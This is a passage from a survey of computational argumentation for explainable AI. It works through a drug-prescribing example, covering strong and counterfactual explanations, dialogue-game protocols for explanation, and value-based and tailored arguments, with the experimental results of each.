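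- **e:** It should be online, to avoid spreading the virus.
- **d:** Online is not the same as meeting in person. (Attacks e.)
- **c:** True, but not in 2020. (Attacks d.)
- **b:** All this flying destroys the environment. (Attacks c and d.)
- **a:** Our small community has little effect on the climate. (Attacks b.)

The only admissible set that contains e is {a, c, e}, but {c, e} is already a strong explanation. If b is present without a, b defeats both c and d, so e is still accepted. If a is also present, a defeats b and c defeats d. The argument about the small community never affects the outcome.

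A strong explanation can therefore be smaller than any extension that contains the argument. It can also contain conflicting arguments, since some may be needed only when a certain other argument is present and others only when that argument is absent. Such a set would confuse readers, because nobody could accept all its arguments at once.

In the prescribing case, the choice of semantics determines which sets count as strong explanations. Under preferred semantics, {A1} is a strong explanation of diuretics, because A1 can always defend itself against A2. Under grounded semantics it is not, because deleting A3 leaves A1 and A2 tied and the grounded extension empty. The smallest strong explanation is then {A1, A3}. Once A4 is added there is none, which is correct because the arguments favour neither drug.

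| Selection | Why diuretics? Before A4 | Why diuretics? After A4 | Why not betablockers? Before A4 | Why not betablockers? After A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related admissible | {A1} or {A1, A3} | {A1} | Not covered | Not covered |
| Basic, preferred semantics | {A1, A3} | {A1} | {A1, A3} | {A1} |
| Smallest sufficient | {A1} | {A1} | {A1} or {A3} | {A1} or {A3} |
| Necessary | {A1} | {A1} | {A3} | {A1} |
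| Smallest strong, preferred semantics | {A1} | {A1} | Not covered | Not covered |
| Smallest strong, grounded semantics | {A1, A3} | None | Not covered | Not covered |

(After A4, "why diuretics?" means why A1 is credulously accepted, and "why not betablockers?" means why A2 is not sceptically accepted.)

Strong explanations cover only acceptance. For rejection, Borg and Bex describe a counterpart developed by Saribatur, Wallner and Woltran. It looks for a part of the graph in which the argument is rejected and stays rejected however much of the rest is added back. Before A4 is added, this method would pick A3 as the reason against betablockers. It would not pick A1, because A1 and A2 alone only tie.

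Strong explanations are hard to check. A program can verify that a set is admissible in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. Ulbricht and Wallner prove that verifying a strong explanation is coNP-complete under grounded semantics and Π₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still, under admissible, complete, preferred and stable semantics. The obvious method searches for a suitable extension for every combination of arguments outside the explanation, and thirty such arguments have more than a billion combinations.

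If the argument belongs to the grounded extension, that extension is itself a strong explanation and is quick to compute, but it may be the same list of hundreds of arguments that the explanation was meant to shorten. Basic explanations take less computation. Once the extensions are known, Borg and Bex's algorithm computes these explanations in polynomial time, and the necessary arguments for acceptance are those that all the sets of defenders share. However, the algorithm does not find all the sufficient sets, and the extensions must still be computed first. Under preferred semantics, even deciding whether an argument belongs to any extension is NP-complete.

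### Why this and not that

A doctor is likely to ask a contrastive question, such as "Why diuretics and not betablockers?" Borg and Bex leave contrastive explanation to future work, but their definitions provide most of an answer. A program can use these definitions to explain why A1 is in and why A2 is out, then look for what makes the difference.

Hypertension does not explain the choice between the two drugs, since it supports both equally. The mutual defeat between A1 and A2 does not explain it either, because it is symmetrical, so only A3 is left. Before A4 is introduced, a good contrastive answer is that both drugs treat hypertension, but this patient has emphysema, which counts against betablockers.

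Once A4 is added, and without a ranking, the program no longer favors diuretics, so the question rests on a false assumption. Printing {A1} would wrongly suggest that the program still favors them. It should reply that the two drugs are tied.

If the knowledge base ranks r1 above r2, diuretics win again, but none of the selection methods can show why. A2 no longer defeats A1, so A1 has no defeaters and its basic explanation is empty. For such cases, Borg and Bex suggest telling the user that no defense is needed because there are no conflicts. That would be misleading here, because there was a conflict and the ranking settled it. A contrastive explanation has to include the ranking, which is not an argument and so cannot belong to any set of arguments.

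### What would have to change

Someone who disagrees with a decision may care less about the reasons for it than about what would reverse it, which a counterfactual explanation describes. For extensions, Ulbricht and Wallner mention another method by Fan and Toni that finds the fewest arguments or attacks to remove to make a rejected argument acceptable. Before A4 is added, removing A3 is enough to make betablockers credulously acceptable.

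Borg and Bex object that removing exactly one argument is not always possible when arguments come from rules and premises, because removing a premise also removes every other argument built on it. The instruction "remove A3" also doesn't specify whether the doctor should dispute its premise or its rule.

Kampik and colleagues define strength change explanations for arguments with numerical strengths. The user specifies a desired ranking of some arguments and a set of mutable arguments, whose base scores can change. An explanation is a set of new base scores for mutable arguments that produces the desired ranking. It is optimal if no other explanation changes the base scores less in total.

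The prescribing case is small enough to solve by hand with DF-QuAD. Let b₁ and b₂ be the base scores of A1 and A2, and let s₃ be the final strength of A3. The final strengths s₁ and s₂ of the two drugs then satisfy:

- s₁ = b₁(1 − s₂)
- s₂ = b₂(1 − s₃)(1 − s₁)

Solving these shows that betablockers rank above diuretics exactly when b₂(1 − s₃) is greater than b₁. If all the base scores start at 0.5, s₃ is 0.5 before A4 and 0.25 after it. Changing one base score at a time then gives these results:

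| Mutable argument | To put betablockers first, before A4 | To put betablockers first, after A4 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Lower it below 0.25 | Lower it below 0.375 |
| A2 | Impossible | Raise it above about 0.67 |
| A3 | Impossible, since 0 gives a tie | Impossible, since 0 gives a tie |
| A4 | Not in the graph | Impossible, since 1 gives a tie |

The last row is useful to a doctor who thinks the mix-up in the files should have settled the matter. Even complete confidence in A4 only makes the two drugs equal, so the doctor also needs a reason to prefer betablockers. The smallest further change is to lower the score of A1 by slightly more than 0.125, but that would be strange advice if nobody doubts that diuretics work. The total change measures only how much the scores change, so whoever chooses the mutable arguments has to exclude changes that make no medical sense.

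Sometimes no explanation exists. Under the common gradual methods, for example, two arguments with the same attackers and supporters cannot swap places unless at least one of their own base scores can change. Kampik and colleagues also tested a search program on random graphs of 59 to 104 arguments, arranged in layers so that each layer affects only the next. They generated 100 graphs for each of four structures and asked the program to put the arguments in the last layer in a given order:

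| Mutable arguments | Success with 3 outcomes to order | Success with 8 outcomes to order |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 99–100% |
| Middle layers only | 83–87% | 24–33% |
| First layer only | 0–3% | 0% |

The last row matters most for contesting a decision. In a loan application, facts about the applicant naturally belong in the first layer, and they are often all that the applicant can change. Kampik and colleagues note that a failed search may mean that no solution exists, that the program stopped too early, or that it got stuck. An applicant should therefore not be told "nothing you can do would help" just because the search failed.

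The result of a successful search still needs careful wording, because raising one base score by 0.1 can strengthen another argument, while raising the score slightly further can weaken that argument. An explanation that says "raise this score to at least 0.6" may therefore be wrong even if raising it to exactly 0.6 works.

### When the shortest explanation is the wrong one

People usually prefer simpler explanations, but the shortest one can leave out something a doctor needs to know. Before A4 is introduced, the shortest explanation for prescribing diuretics is that the patient has hypertension, which is an equally good reason to prescribe betablockers. If the pharmacy has run out of diuretics, a doctor who has seen only this explanation might switch a patient with emphysema to betablockers. The longer explanation {A1, A3} prevents this mistake by adding just one argument.

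Selecting explanations with the fewest premises can also leave out relevant cases. In an example based on a Dutch police system for complaints about online fraud, Borg and Bex found that the basic explanations with the fewest premises left out fraud involving fake products, because the arguments for that kind of fraud need more premises. They call minimality "a rather crude measure". Their sufficient explanations did include the fake products.

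The basic answer also leaves out objections that have already failed. After A4 is added, the basic answer to "why not betablockers?" is {A1}, which doesn't mention emphysema. A doctor who sees emphysema in the patient's file then can't tell whether the program overlooked it.

It would be better to decide what the explanation must establish before looking for the shortest one that does so. If it must show that diuretics win outright, a strong explanation under grounded semantics cannot leave out A3. If it must also address the emphysema in the file, it has to include both A3 and A4, even though A3 lost. A program can apply the first requirement automatically, but the second requires information about which objection the doctor has in mind.

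## The dialogical layer: explanation as an exchange of moves

Letting a doctor raise an objection is the simplest way for a program to find out what it is. The dialogical layer supplies the rules for such exchanges. Researchers usually model these exchanges as dialogue games, in which players take turns to claim, question, argue and concede. According to *Argumentation Without Arguments* (2010), the first formal dialogue systems for argument appeared in the 1970s, in work by the argumentation theorists Hamblin, Woods, Walton and Mackenzie.

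### The parts of a dialogue game

Arioua and Croitoru (2015), in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, describe a game for arguing, adapted from one of Prakken's, that has all the usual parts. Players have a fixed set of moves, and reply rules determine which moves can answer which. A reply either attacks the earlier move or surrenders to it:

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender |
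|---|---|---|
| Claim a statement | Ask why | Concede the statement |
| Ask why | Argue for the statement | Retract the statement |
| Put forward an argument | Ask why about a premise, or put forward a counterargument | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
| Concede or retract | None | None |

Each player also has commitments, the statements they have publicly taken on. Claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the player's commitments, and putting forward an argument adds its premises and conclusion. Retracting a statement removes it. Castagna, McBurney and Parsons (2024) point out in *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* that players have a duty to defend their commitments but need not believe them. Termination rules determine when the game ends, typically when no legal move remains, and outcome rules determine who has won.

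Under these rules, a question can force the program to argue for a claim or retract it. An argumentation framework can't represent this, because its arrows connect arguments and a question is not an argument. Suppose the program puts forward A3, the argument from emphysema, and the doctor asks what supports the claim that the patient has emphysema. In the original knowledge base emphysema is a bare premise, so the program can only repeat the claim or retract it.

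The right rules depend on what the players want. Castagna and colleagues extend a standard classification by Walton and Krabbe, which includes these types:

- **Persuasion:** one party tries to get another to accept a claim.
- **Inquiry:** the parties work together on a question that none of them can answer alone.
- **Information-seeking:** one party asks another who probably knows the answer.
- **Deliberation:** the parties decide together what to do.
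- **Negotiation:** the parties bargain over something scarce.

A single consultation can pass through several of these. A doctor might ask what the program recommends, dispute the answer, and then decide on the treatment with the patient.

### A game the machine plays against itself

Computer scientists use such games for two purposes that are easy to confuse. In one, a program plays both the proponent and opponent of an argument to test it, which Castagna and colleagues compare to a dialogue that an agent has "within itself". In the other, the program talks to a person.

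The system's internal opponent raises every defeater in the framework, so an argument is acceptable if the proponent can answer them all. When a person stops objecting, that is weaker evidence of acceptability, because they may only be tired. But a person can also raise an objection that the framework does not contain.

A dispute tree records the game inside the machine:

- The root is the argument under test, which belongs to the proponent.
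- Below each of the proponent's arguments are all the arguments that defeat it. These belong to the opponent.
- Below each of the opponent's arguments is a single reply, with which the proponent defeats it.

The proponent fails if any of the opponent's arguments has no reply, or if the proponent's own arguments conflict with one another. Otherwise, the proponent's arguments form an admissible set, and the argument under test is credulously accepted under preferred semantics. For grounded acceptance, *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation*, by Ho and Schlobach, also requires the tree to be finite.

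The prescribing case shows why this condition is necessary. Before A4 is added, the proponent opens with A1, the argument for diuretics, and the opponent has only one reply, A2. The proponent answers with A3, which nothing defeats, so the tree (A1, A2, A3) is finite and A1 is in the grounded extension. If the proponent instead answered A2 by repeating A1, the opponent could repeat A2, and so on forever. That infinite tree shows only that A1 is credulously accepted.

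Once A4 is available, the proponent can no longer win with A3, because the opponent replies with A4, which the proponent cannot answer. The only other line of play repeats A1 and A2 endlessly. A1 and A2 therefore both fail the grounded test but pass the credulous one. A program can avoid playing forever by forbidding the proponent to repeat an argument within a branch of the grounded game.

As an explanation, the finite tree has an advantage over the set {A1, A3} because it also contains A2, the argument that lost, and its order shows that A3 is there to answer A2. A lost game can also explain a rejection. Before A4 is added, a proponent who opens with betablockers has no reply when the opponent plays A3, and this completely answers the question "why not betablockers?"

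### Is Victor a researcher?

The main example in *Dialogue-based Explanations* is a game of this kind that a user reads after it ends. It reuses the university example, in which the records about Victor conflict because he assists on KD, an undergraduate course, and teaches KR, but no teaching assistant is a lecturer. The records contain two more facts: Victor also teaches KD, and KR is a graduate course. Anyone who teaches a graduate course is a full professor, full professors are researchers, and no teaching assistant is a researcher. When a user asks whether Victor is a researcher, the system answers "possibly".

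The explanation is a dialogue of eight moves. The proponent claims that Victor is a researcher (move 1), gives the reason that he is a full professor (2), and supports that reason with the fact that he teaches KR, a graduate course (3). The opponent objects that Victor is a teaching assistant (4), because he assists on KD, an undergraduate course (5). The proponent replies that Victor cannot be a teaching assistant because he is a lecturer (6), since he teaches KD (7). The opponent then concedes that Victor is a researcher (8).

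This gives the user more than a list of the relevant facts, since it includes both the steps of reasoning and the conflict. (The proponent did not need KD for the last reply. Victor's teaching KR also makes him a lecturer.)

The word "possibly" comes from the different ways to make the records consistent. A repair is a consistent selection of the facts to which nobody can add another fact without creating a contradiction. There are three:

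- Remove the fact that Victor assists on KD.
- Remove the fact that KD is an undergraduate course.
- Keep both of those facts and remove the facts that Victor teaches KD and KR.

Victor is a researcher in the first two repairs but not in the third. Ho and Schlobach call an answer possible if it follows from at least one repair and plausible if it follows from all of them. The surest answers follow from the facts that all the repairs share, which here means only that KR is a graduate course. (They list six repairs, but two of these are parts of larger ones, and another is inconsistent because Victor is both a lecturer and a teaching assistant in it. The answer is still "possibly".)

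The dialogue hardly conveys this uncertainty, because it ends with the opponent conceding. The opponent could have defended the claim that Victor is a teaching assistant equally well in a separate dialogue, and a user who asks "why only possibly?" needs to see that one too. The eight-move dialogue ended only because the opponent conceded while it still had a reply. Being a teaching assistant contradicts being a lecturer, so the opponent could have repeated move 4 against move 6, and the two sides could have continued forever.

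A dialogue procedure is sound if winning guarantees acceptance, and complete if every accepted statement has a winning dialogue. In the paper's main theorems, Ho and Schlobach prove soundness for three kinds of acceptance. The credulous and grounded tests are roughly those described above, and the sceptical test also requires that none of the opponent's arguments belong to an admissible set. However, the theorems concern the framework drawn from the dialogue and assume that the players leave nothing important unsaid. If we drew a framework from Victor's eight moves alone, nothing would attack the claim that he is a lecturer, and "researcher" would wrongly pass the grounded test.

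Completeness holds only when the program can finish building its arguments. Suppose the rules are that every P is a Q and every Q is a P, and the records state that *a* is a P. A program that works backwards from "*a* is a P" may look for "*a* is a Q", then for "*a* is a P" again, and never stop, although the answer is in the records. Ho and Schlobach therefore restrict completeness to knowledge bases without such circular rules.

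### Protocols for talking to a person

A person who asks "why?" may want an argument or an explanation, and it is not always clear which. *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011) gives the example of Allen, who wants a city to protect its old warehouses because they are architecturally valuable. Beth asks why they are so valuable. She wants an argument if she doubts that they are, and an explanation if she accepts that they are but does not see why. A doctor who asks "why diuretics?" could likewise want either.

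Walton (2011), in *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, treats explanation as a distinct type of dialogue with opening, explanation and closing stages. As Arioua and Croitoru summarize it, the explainer first asserts something both parties accept as true, and the explainee asks for an explanation. The explainer offers one or admits to having none. The explainee can then ask for more or say they understand. At the end, the dialogue can shift to an examination that tests the explainee's understanding.

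Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, objected that such models were idealized and mostly untested. They derived a protocol from 398 recorded dialogues, which they labeled by hand:

| Kind of dialogue | Source | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Same explainee, different explainers | Journalists' interviews | 88 |
| Same explainer, different explainees | Journalists' interviews | 30 |
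| A program explains to a person | Chatbot transcripts | 68 |
| A person explains to a program | Chatbot transcripts | 17 |
| Written questions and answers | Reddit "ask me anything" sessions | 50 |
| Several explainees | Supreme court transcripts | 145 |

In their protocol, a dialogue opens with a question, an explanation or an argument. The explainer can answer a question or ask what it means. The explainee can acknowledge the answer, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument inside the explanation, and the players return to the explanation when the argument ends. People argued in the interviews and in court but hardly at all with chatbots, so designers who studied only existing chatbots might conclude that users don't want to object.

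Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol with 14 people playing the train game Ticket to Ride. A software agent predicted where the player's opponent would build, and a hidden human turned the predictions into chat messages. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. The other five broke its order, for example when a player asked a question and began an argument before getting an answer. This is good evidence that people can talk within the protocol, but the experiment did not measure whether the explanations helped them.

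The Explanation–Question–Response protocol of Castagna and colleagues combines information-seeking with persuasion, so the players never have to switch to another dialogue game. The explainer states an explanation, and the explainee can deny part of it or ask for its grounds. In their example, the explainer says that it will rain soon because it is windy and dark clouds are coming. The explainee asks why, since it is sunny, and the explainer cites the forecast on Channel 717. The explainee denies that the channel is reliable, even about the weather. If the explainer accepts this, it concedes and loses.

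The explainer wins if the explainee runs out of objections and concedes. If either player ends by rejecting the other's last argument, the game is a draw. Castagna and colleagues interpret a draw as a rational disagreement between players with different preferences. The explainee may not repeat an objection that the explainer has already answered, so the game cannot loop.

### Can an objection change the decision?

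In Walton's dialogue, both parties have to accept the thing to be explained before they start. This works if the agreed fact is that the program recommended diuretics, but a doctor who thinks the recommendation is wrong needs a different dialogue.

Arioua and Croitoru extend Walton's system so that the explainee can dispute a statement within the explanation. If the doctor doubts that the patient has emphysema, the players shift to the arguing game and return to the explanation when it is over. The doctor can dispute only the explanation, not the fact it explains. If the doctor wins, the explanation counts as unsuccessful unless the explainer can repair it, but the recommendation stays the same.

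The protocol of Madumal and colleagues lets the explainer accept an objection but does not specify what happens next. In one Ticket to Ride dialogue, the agent predicted a route from Pittsburgh to Houston, the player replied that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the agent agreed that the opponent was now looking at El Paso. The prediction algorithm used the opponent's gaze and actions, not the player's remarks, so the objection could prompt a new message but could not affect the prediction. The protocol also allows an argument to end with an unanswered counterargument.

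In the Explanation–Question–Response protocol, an objection can defeat the explanation. Castagna and colleagues sketch a proof that the explainer wins or draws exactly when its opening argument belongs to an admissible set. Suppose the program opens with A1, the doctor replies with A2, the program answers with A3, and the doctor replies with A4. The program can concede A4 and use A1 against A2, so it can still avoid defeat.

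The theorem therefore gives the program the same guarantee before and after A4, although diuretics are the only acceptable drug before A4 and tie with betablockers after it. A doctor would want to know which is true. Even if the program loses, the protocol has no move for revising the recommendation, so somebody would have to connect the outcome to the system that made the recommendation.

*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) treats explanation as an exchange of moves between a machine and a human who disagree about a claim. Each has a private graph of arguments, linked by attacks and supports, and gives each argument a base score. They take turns adding attacks and supports to a shared graph. Each then copies the other's contributions into their private graph, gives any new argument a base score, and recalculates the claim's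 strength. The exchange succeeds when both are for the claim, both are against it, or both are neutral.

In their worked example, the machine gives the claim a base score of 0.7. It knows a strong reason against the claim (0.8), a further argument that supports this reason (0.6), and a weak reason in favor (0.4). DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.336, and anything below 0.5 counts as being against it. The human, who knows other arguments, is in favor at 0.712. The human could make either of two contributions:

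| The human's contribution | Base score the machine gives it | Machine's strength for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.336 |
| An attack on the reason against | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| A support for the reason in favor | 0.5 | 0.546 |

The attack leaves the machine opposed, while the support changes its mind, although the machine gives the attack the higher base score. The attack only lowers the reason against from 0.92 to 0.8, but the support raises the reason in favor from 0.4 to 0.7. (Choosing the argument most likely to persuade is a matter for the rhetorical layer.)

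Whether an objection succeeds also depends on how far the machine trusts the human. With the same formulas, the support changes the machine's mind if its base score is above about 0.39, but the attack needs about 0.74. If the machine gives both a score of 0, neither has any effect. Rago and colleagues varied this trust in simulations, with 1,000 exchanges for each setting:

| Base score for the human's arguments | Conflicts resolved | Of these, human adopted the machine's original stance |
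|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |

More trust led to more agreement, mainly because the machine changed its position more often. That is good only if the human is right, which the simulation couldn't test because it had no right answers. The human was also simulated, with random base scores lowered slightly to imitate confirmation bias. A hospital would not want a machine to give full weight to every objection, since some doctors will be mistaken about the patient's lungs. The hospital could instead have each objection scored by the evidence behind it, so that a matching patient measurement counts for more than a doctor's hunch.

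### How can the system tell that the user has understood?

Agreement is the only sign that an argumentative exchange has succeeded, but it is poor evidence of understanding. A doctor may accept the program's recommendation of diuretics just because the program is usually right. Two players can also agree for different reasons, since each evaluates the arguments privately.

Madumal and colleagues rely on the explainee's acknowledgment, such as "I see", as a sign of understanding. They found no separate examination stage in their recordings, so people probably usually rely on acknowledgment too. But people also say "I see" to be polite or to end a conversation. In five of the six groups, conversations most often ended with an explanation, so a system may get no acknowledgment of its last explanation.

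Arioua and Croitoru keep a list of statements the explainee has not yet understood. A statement goes on the list when the explainee asks for an explanation of it, and comes off when the explainee says they understand it. The explanation succeeds if the list is empty at the end. They acknowledge that an empty list does not guarantee understanding. A confused patient who asks nothing further adds nothing to the list. A statement also comes off the list if the explainer wins an argument about it, but a doctor can be convinced that a patient has emphysema and still not understand why that rules out beta blockers.

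Castagna and colleagues argue that any dialogue the explainer wins transfers understanding, because the participants agree on a language and a logic beforehand and so share an understanding of the topic. They thereby assume much of what an explanation has to achieve. A patient who does not know the word "contraindication" does not share the language, and will not learn the word just because the explainer wins the dialogue. Castagna and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

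Walton's examination is the most promising of these methods because the explainee has to use the explanation. In the prescribing case, once A4 has removed the objection to betablockers, the program could ask the doctor what should happen if a new scan shows that the patient has emphysema after all. A doctor who has followed the reasoning will answer that betablockers are ruled out again. The program can check the answer by adding an argument from the scan and recomputing the extensions. A wrong answer would suggest which step to explain next.

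## The rhetorical layer: fitting the explanation to its audience

A doctor and a patient may both ask why the program recommends diuretics, but the same answer will rarely suit both. The rhetorical layer is about adapting an explanation to its audience. A program can adapt at least five things:

- **Selection:** A patient who pays for the drug may want to hear about its price, which may not interest a hospital doctor.
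- **Order:** The recommendation can come before the reasons or after them.
- **Detail:** The doctor may want to see rule r3 and the lung specialist's report, while one sentence may be enough for the patient.
- **Wording:** "This drug could be bad for your lungs" can replace "emphysema is a contraindication".
- **Medium:** The explanation can be a text, a table, a chart or a conversation.

To choose a suitable explanation, the program needs information about which words the person understands, what they already know and believe, what they care about, and why they are asking. Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou (2023), in *Clash of the Explainers*, propose storing these facts in a model of the explainee, which a program then uses to argue about which explanation method to choose. In their example, an estate agency has to explain a computer's price estimate to someone selling a house. They assume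 an accurate model of the seller is already available. In practice, getting one is much of the work, and if the model is wrong, the explanation will not suit the seller.

### From the New Rhetoric to computer programs

The idea of an audience comes from *The New Rhetoric*, by the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, which appeared in English in 1969. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation*, the book's key insight is that whether an argument is acceptable depends on the people it addresses, as well as on the argument itself and the counterarguments. Perelman's background was in law, where both parties to a case may have sound arguments that appeal to different values, and the judge still has to choose between them.

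Atkinson and Bench-Capon add the philosopher John Searle's distinction between beliefs, which have to fit the world, and actions, which change the world to fit what people want. There is only one world, so the question of whether the patient has emphysema has a right answer. But two reasonable people who agree on all the facts can still want different drugs.

*Towards Computational Rhetoric* (Grasso, 2002) proposes a way for programs to generate arguments based on the New Rhetoric. Grasso calls an argument rhetorical if it depends heavily on how the audience sees the world and is more about evaluation than truth. Roughly, such an argument transfers a good or bad value from one thing to another. For example, a patient who values unbroken sleep may come to value a drug that does not wake them at night.

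Grasso also describes earlier systems that adapted their arguments. One put the conclusion last when the argument was long or unconvincing. Another advised students on courses and chose words, such as "many" or "few" assignments, to support its conclusion. Grasso and two colleagues had also compared texts about drug prescriptions written by a computer and by people. The computer's texts had the same overall characteristics but lacked the argumentative techniques that made the human ones stronger.

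### When the audience's values decide

In 2003, Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, made the audience part of the graph of arguments. A value-based argumentation framework consists of:

- a finite set of arguments
- the attacks between them
- a set of values
- a function that gives each argument the value it promotes
- a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values

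An argument X defeats an argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank Y's value above X's. The attack therefore succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or if the audience has no preference between their values. A program finds what an audience accepts by deleting the attacks that fail and applying an ordinary semantics to the rest.

This gives a principled way to break the tie between A1 and A2. Suppose A1 promotes low cost and A2 promotes daily comfort. (This is an assumption for the example, not a claim about the real drugs.) A3 and A4 are about facts, and Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience ranks first, because it would be wishful thinking to ignore a fact out of preference. There are then two audiences to consider:

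| Audience | Attack that fails | Accepted before A4 | Accepted after A4 | Drug after A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks low cost above comfort | A2 on A1 | {A1, A3} | {A1, A4} | Diuretics |
| Ranks comfort above low cost | A1 on A2 | {A1, A3} | {A2, A4} | Betablockers |

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. Before A4 is added, A1 is objectively acceptable, so a doctor and a patient can agree on diuretics even if they disagree about cost and comfort. After A4 is added, A1 and A2 are both only subjectively acceptable, so it becomes useful to discuss the patient's priorities.

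Audiences can also accept the same conclusion for different reasons. In one of Bench-Capon's examples, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin and takes some from Carla's house to save his life. One argument is that saving a life justifies this. An objection is that it infringes Carla's property rights, and the reply is that it doesn't if Hal compensates her. People who rank life above property can dismiss the objection without the reply, while those who rank property higher need the reply to reach the same conclusion, that Hal was justified. An explanation for the second group should therefore mention compensation.

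If no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, each audience has exactly one preferred extension. If A1 and A2 both promoted comfort, ranking the values would not break the tie between them. The ranking also doesn't resolve the conflict between A4 and the premise E, because both are about facts. That conflict still depends on the hospital's evidence of a mix-up. Checking whether every possible audience accepts an argument can be slow, because ten values have more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

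The result depends on how the arguments are labelled. If someone gave A3 the value "safety" instead of treating it as a fact, a patient who ranks comfort first would accept both A2 and A3 before A4 is added. The patient would then accept a prescription based on r2 and also the conclusion that r2 does not apply. This cannot happen in ASPIC+, because an undercut always succeeds. Patients do sometimes accept a risk for the sake of comfort, but they should make that choice knowingly rather than have it follow from a label in the knowledge base.

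An argumentation scheme can make the labels visible. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use one in *Levels of Reasoning With Legal Cases*. In it, an argument for an action states the current circumstances, the action, the new circumstances it would bring about, the goal this would achieve, and the value it would promote. The scheme has sixteen critical questions. If A1 had this form, a patient could ask whether diuretics really are cheaper, or whether another drug would be just as cheap.

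Bench-Capon's framework gives each argument only one value, but an argument for a drug may rest on both its low cost and its comfort. *Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* extends the theory to arguments with several values. Modgil and Bench-Capon show in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* that people can also argue about how to rank values. For example, a doctor might argue that comfort should come first because patients stop taking drugs that disrupt their day.

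### Adapting the presentation without changing the decision

In the prescribing case, changing the audience changes the drug. This makes sense if the patient is helping to choose the treatment, but not if the decision has already been made and the patient only wants to know why.

Suppose the hospital chose diuretics because they cost less, and the patient cares more about comfort. If the program recomputes the result with the patient's ranking, it will produce an argument for betablockers, but that argument cannot explain why the hospital chose diuretics. The program could instead look for a reason for diuretics that the patient will like, perhaps that they need only one pill a day. That might be true, but it would hide that the hospital decided on cost, and a patient who knew this might offer to pay the difference.

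An explanation of a fixed decision should therefore keep the ranking that produced it. Here, it should tell the patient that the hospital put cost before comfort. The program can still use the patient's priorities to decide what to add, such as how diuretics will affect their day, and it can adapt the order, wording and medium.

There is a simple test for telling the two kinds of adaptation apart. A developer can change the audience profile and run the program again. If the recommended drug changes, the profile is an input to the decision, and the explanation should include it. (This also bears on whether rhetoric is really a separate layer.)

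### Experiments with tailored arguments

Carenini and Moore (2001), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring*, tested a program that recommends houses. It scores each aspect of a house from 0 to 1 according to the buyer's preferences, then takes an average weighted by how much the buyer cares about each aspect. The program recommended the same house differently to two people. For the first, it began with the location and called the quality "good". For the second, it began with the quality, which it called "excellent", and mentioned the Victorian style.

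Unlike a ranking of values, these weights take amounts into account. Suppose a patient gives cost a weight of 0.6 and comfort a weight of 0.4. Diuretics score 0.6 for cost and 0.2 for comfort, and betablockers score 0.5 and 0.9. The weighted totals are 0.44 for diuretics and 0.66 for betablockers, so betablockers come out ahead. A value-based framework would rank diuretics higher because cost ranks first, although the saving is small and the loss of comfort is large.

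In the experiment, 30 people each chose their four favorite houses from a set and then learned about a new house that the program had designed to suit them. Ten people read an argument tailored to their preferences, ten read an argument for an average buyer who cares equally about everything, and ten read no argument. Everyone then rated the new house and their earlier choices. On average, the tailored group rated the new house 0.88 standard deviations above their earlier choices, significantly more than the 0.33 in the group that read the untailored argument (p = 0.04) and the 0.25 in the group that read none (p = 0.03).

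The groups were small, and Carenini and Moore found no significant differences on their other measures. In *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments* (2006), they describe the benefit of tailoring as "only marginally confirmed" but add that other researchers had since found further support for it.

Carenini and Moore were more confident about the effect of length. In another experiment with 30 people, reported in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Argument Conciseness on Argument Effectiveness*, arguments with about 10 of the 19 available pieces of evidence worked significantly better than arguments with about 16. The program selected evidence by multiplying the weight of each aspect by either its score or 1 minus its score, whichever was larger. A short argument can therefore still include serious drawbacks, because an aspect with a weight of 0.4 gets 0.36 whether the buyer strongly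 likes it (0.9) or strongly dislikes it (0.1), but only 0.2 if the buyer is neutral (0.5).

Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, tailored a whole conversation to what people believe and what concerns them. An adviser who addresses the wrong concern will not help, but people who share a concern can also hold different beliefs. For example, two students may both worry about their weight, but one believes that giving up smoking would make them gain weight and the other believes they would lose it.

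Their chatbot argued about whether British universities should stop charging fees of £9,000. It predicted people's concerns from their personality and background, and before each move it simulated 1,000 possible continuations to find the most promising argument. A simpler chatbot chose its counterarguments at random. People gave their opinion on a scale from −3 to 3 before and after the conversation:

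| | Tailored chatbot | Random chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 119 |
| Average change in the chatbot's favor | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Average change when the chatbot answered every argument | 0.165 | 0.203 |

Hadoux and colleagues conclude that tailoring probably helped, because the overall change was statistically significant for the tailored chatbot but not for the random one. This is weak evidence, since testing each chatbot separately does not show that the two differ, and the difference was only 0.023 on a six-point range. When the chatbots answered every argument, the random one did slightly better.

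Those complete conversations also show how much persuasion can differ from the results of the assessment layer. The chatbot won all of them by the standard semantics, yet 37.5% of the people who had one with the tailored chatbot moved away from its position.

### Experiments with interaction and order

Letting people explore an explanation also adapts it, because they can choose the details themselves. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, asked 170 people to choose a hotel for an imaginary holiday. The explanations summarized other guests' reviews in a text, a table or a bar chart. Three of the six versions let people ask for more detail, down to individual comments about a feature such as the rooms. The other three only let them ask for more on why the system recommended a hotel.

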